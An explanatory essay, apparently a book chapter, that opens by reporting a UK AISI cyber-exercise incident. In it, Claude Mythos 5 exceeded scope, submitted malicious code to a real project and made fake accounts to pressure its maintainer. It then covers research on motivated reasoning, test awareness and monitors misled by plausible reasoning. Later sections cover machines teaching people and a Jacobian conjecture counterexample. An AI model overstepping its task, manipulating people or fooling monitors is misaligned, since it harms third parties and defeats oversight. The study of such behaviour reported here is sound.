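In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the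 exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They recreated the situation in a simulator without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the situation in others.

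With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore had far more effect than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

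Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and conduct in just three models.

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of this, although many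 human developers keep such files. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than the less capable Claude models in the comparison, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the researchers lacked detailed information about Mythos 5's training, and their evidence about the cause is indirect.

This is similar to the problem of the person who forgets to carry when adding. Mythos 5 may have learned a rule against harming people and applied it badly, or it may have learned a rule with an unstated exception for difficult tasks. Its good answers to direct questions fit both possibilities, so they are poor evidence of what it will do.

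### When the learner recognises the test

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer, and GPT-5.5 never did.

A low attack rate can be misleading, though. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models' reasoning was more reassuring because it usually described an attack as harmful or out of scope, but it also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values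 and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in real life if it thinks that the people and systems around it are simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real target.

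Still, a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation, since models sometimes believe this when their actions are real. Mythos 5 made this mistake in July. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is simulated.

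More realistic tests would help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues built scenarios that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). However, UK AISI warns that its current methods might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

Developers can also monitor models during real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Many monitors read a model's reasoning, and motivated reasoning can mislead them. In one incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look justified. A monitor would depend less on that reasoning if it also checked whether the actions stayed within the limits of the task.

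## Can machines teach people what they have learned?

In nearly all the lessons so far, the learner was a machine. But a trained model may also contain something people would like to learn. A network that plays chess better than any person must hold useful knowledge of chess in its weights, but nobody can read them like a textbook. Someone has to find a concept in those weights and put it into a form that a person can use.

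The second of these jobs can be hard even when the first is easy. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can inspect every part of it. Yet *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts struggled to understand the trees that early researchers trained on endgames, because the trees were so complex. In the 1980s the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a standard for machines that teach, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it only if people who study what it has learned do better at the task than people who study only the examples.

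### Highlighting the part that matters

Biederman and Shiffrar noticed how male and female chicks differ only after an expert had circled the right spot in each picture. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to find the spots instead. They trained it on labelled images and calculated which regions of each image contributed most to the correct label. People then learned from 20 images, one at a time. For each image, they guessed the category, saw the right answer and, in some groups, saw the important regions flash on and off.

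An algorithm also chose the images for some groups. It modelled a learner as holding one hypothesis at a time and switching when an image contradicts it. It picked the images that should reduce the learner's errors fastest. In the version with highlights, it also favoured typical images and small, clear highlights. About 40 online workers tried each method on each subject. These are their average scores on 20 new images.

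| What people learned from | Five butterfly species | Three kinds of retinal scan | Three Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images with labels | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images with labels and highlights | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Chosen images with labels | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Chosen images with labels and highlights | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The retinal scans were probably the least familiar images, and choosing and highlighting together raised the score on them by 21 points. For butterflies the differences were small. For Chinese characters, the full method did worst of all. The fourth image it chose showed the same character as the third, but in very different handwriting, and most people got it wrong. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence, so they all saw this image early on.

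The algorithm had measured the similarity of images using the network's internal features, which don't match what people find similar. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore asked online workers to group the characters by appearance, and rated the clarity of the highlights by hand. With this information, the full method scored 65.4%. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which mattered more. It does fit the earlier finding that a teacher who chooses examples has to know the learner.

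The network had learned these categories from people's labels, and retina specialists had labelled the eye scans. It was therefore passing on human expertise rather than a discovery of its own.

### When an explanation makes people worse

A machine that learns by playing a game can find a strategy that nobody gave it. Ai and colleagues had a machine learn to win at noughts and crosses through inductive logic programming, the method used to learn the rules for block towers. The machine produced logical rules, which the researchers translated into sentences. The rules rely on the idea of a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

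| Position | The program's rule | Effect of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | None |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none | Better play |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can still win in two moves | Worse play |

Many adults already play noughts and crosses well, and trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, so the researchers disguised it. In their Island Game, players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but the board looks nothing like it.

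All participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. In between, they chose moves in nine practice positions and learned which choice was right. One group also saw text and pictures that applied the program's rule to the position and showed why the other move would fail. The effects in the table come from 58 online participants with middling initial scores, split evenly between the two groups. A separate comparison of nine university students was too small to show a clear effect.

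Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, two conditions that a rule must meet for a person to benefit from it.

- **It must be simple enough to learn.** If the rule is too complex, the explanation does harm.
- **It must save effort when someone applies it.** If using the rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, the explanation brings no benefit.

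For the first condition, they assume that people learn a strategy by searching through possible ones. The number of possible strategies with $n$ clauses, or separate logical statements, is at most

$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of basic notions and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the game there are four templates, two basic notions (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, which gives $32^n$. Judging from how well participants could describe their own strategies, Ai and colleagues estimate that the online group could manage two clauses and the students four. That means about 1,000 and one million possible strategies. The rule for winning in three moves takes seven clauses when written out in full, which makes about 34 billion.

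The second condition is assessed by counting the symbols that someone has to keep in mind at each step. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort because a player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since people would complete a line anyway.

The window is a plausible account of the results, but this experiment tests it only weakly. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people can manage from the same participants whose scores they wanted to explain, and they used only three kinds of position. They attribute the harm to partial learning. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets the rest might well do worse than one who just looks at the board. AI agents also had trouble with length, and gained much more from compact skill files than from comprehensive ones.

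### Teaching the parts first

One way to bring a complex rule within the window is to teach it in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that let them compare only two fruits at a time. Merging meant combining two ordered rows into one, and sorting meant putting a jumbled row in order.

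The researchers analysed the results of 79 people in four groups. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group also received explanations of merging, based on rules that a logic program had learned. Nobody received an explanation of sorting.

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test. Ai and colleagues argue that this order leaves less to search through. A program that already has merging can define sorting with three clauses that draw on eight named operations. Without merging, it needs five clauses and six operations. By their measure, having merging reduces the search from $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possibilities to $8^3 = 512$.

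Recent practice is a simpler explanation, however. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned merging first had only just practised sorting, while the others had spent the time in between on merging. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the scores.

The explanations themselves made no significant difference to people's scores at either task. The cognitive window predicts this for merging, because the program's rule describes steps that people would take anyway. But a test with about 20 people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit, so the result only weakly supports the prediction.

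The explanations may still have changed how people worked. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number of people who used something like quick sort at least once rose from seven in training to 13 of 20 in the test. Quick sort picks one item, separates the rest into lighter and heavier piles, and then sorts each pile the same way. These attempts scored 0.83 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the group's other attempts. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from two to nine of 20.

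People with no programming background came close to these algorithms in a single session, which is impressive. But the researchers looked at several strategies in every group and reported the most distinctive changes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Chess ideas without names

Logic programs produce rules that a person can at least read. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, produces only moves and the activity of a neural network. It learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, although it was not trained on human games.

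Looking for familiar concepts can't reveal unfamiliar ones, though, and much of a program's strength may come from them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examined another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

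Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without using human labels. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a pattern $v$ in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the chosen one:

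$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of a worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured patterns that involve few parts of the network, since a concept should leave out irrelevant details. Any other position whose best continuation meets the same condition is an example of the concept.

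This produced many candidate concepts, some well known and others specific to a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Language models had similarly failed to convey some concepts to each other in words.

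They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. For each one, they tried to reconstruct its pattern from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, and separately from its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept only the concepts they could always reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this test shows that a concept is unusual in human games, but a grandmaster could still understand it.

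Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
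|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

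Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, but say their description may not fully capture it. The grandmaster therefore improved without anyone having a good definition of the concept. Chick sexers also learned from examples alone, but researchers later put the rule into words.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had few participants, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The improvement may therefore come partly from a general lesson, such as to look for strange moves, and a comparison group would have shown whether it did. The test with earlier versions of AlphaZero included such a comparison. The researchers think players at this level are less susceptible to this effect because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious.

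The average gain is also less certain than it seems. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if they calculated the standard error across the 13 concepts in the usual way, these results imply that it should be at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the reported figures.

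### A counterexample that was easier to check than to understand

In mathematics, a machine can give people a complete and correct result that they still don't understand. The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Some of these maps are locally invertible, so inputs close to each other always give different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map must also be invertible as a whole, so that no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

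In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The counterexample is a map with three inputs and three outputs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked proof, dated the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

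Checking the map $F$ by hand is also quick. A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant, which is non-zero wherever a map is locally invertible, equals −2 everywhere. Three different inputs nevertheless give the same output:

$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14) = F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac14,0,0)$$

This settles the question but doesn't explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the construction at first looks like "a massive miracle". The map's polynomials have degree seven, so its determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, but all of them cancel. A general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find the map.

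In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not why those combinations have their particular coefficients. Other mathematicians found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it using little specialised algebra. He discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several of the calculations.

Tao's version starts from multiplication. The cubic $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor, so we can't tell from the product alone which two factors were multiplied. But if we know that the linear factor was close to $x-1$, its root must be the cubic's root near 1. Once we also fix the scale of the factors, we can recover both. Multiplication is therefore invertible locally but not globally, as a counterexample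 has to be.

It still has the wrong number of dimensions, because a linear and a quadratic factor have five coefficients between them and a cubic has four. Fixing the scale removes one dimension from the inputs. Tao then considers only the cubics in a three-dimensional slice, which leaves three dimensions on each side. The pairs of factors that produce these cubics must also form ordinary three-dimensional space, up to a polynomial change of variables. Only one of the three kinds of slice meets this condition, and it gives essentially the map that Alpöge announced, including its coefficients.

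Tao can prove by calculation that this slice works, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.
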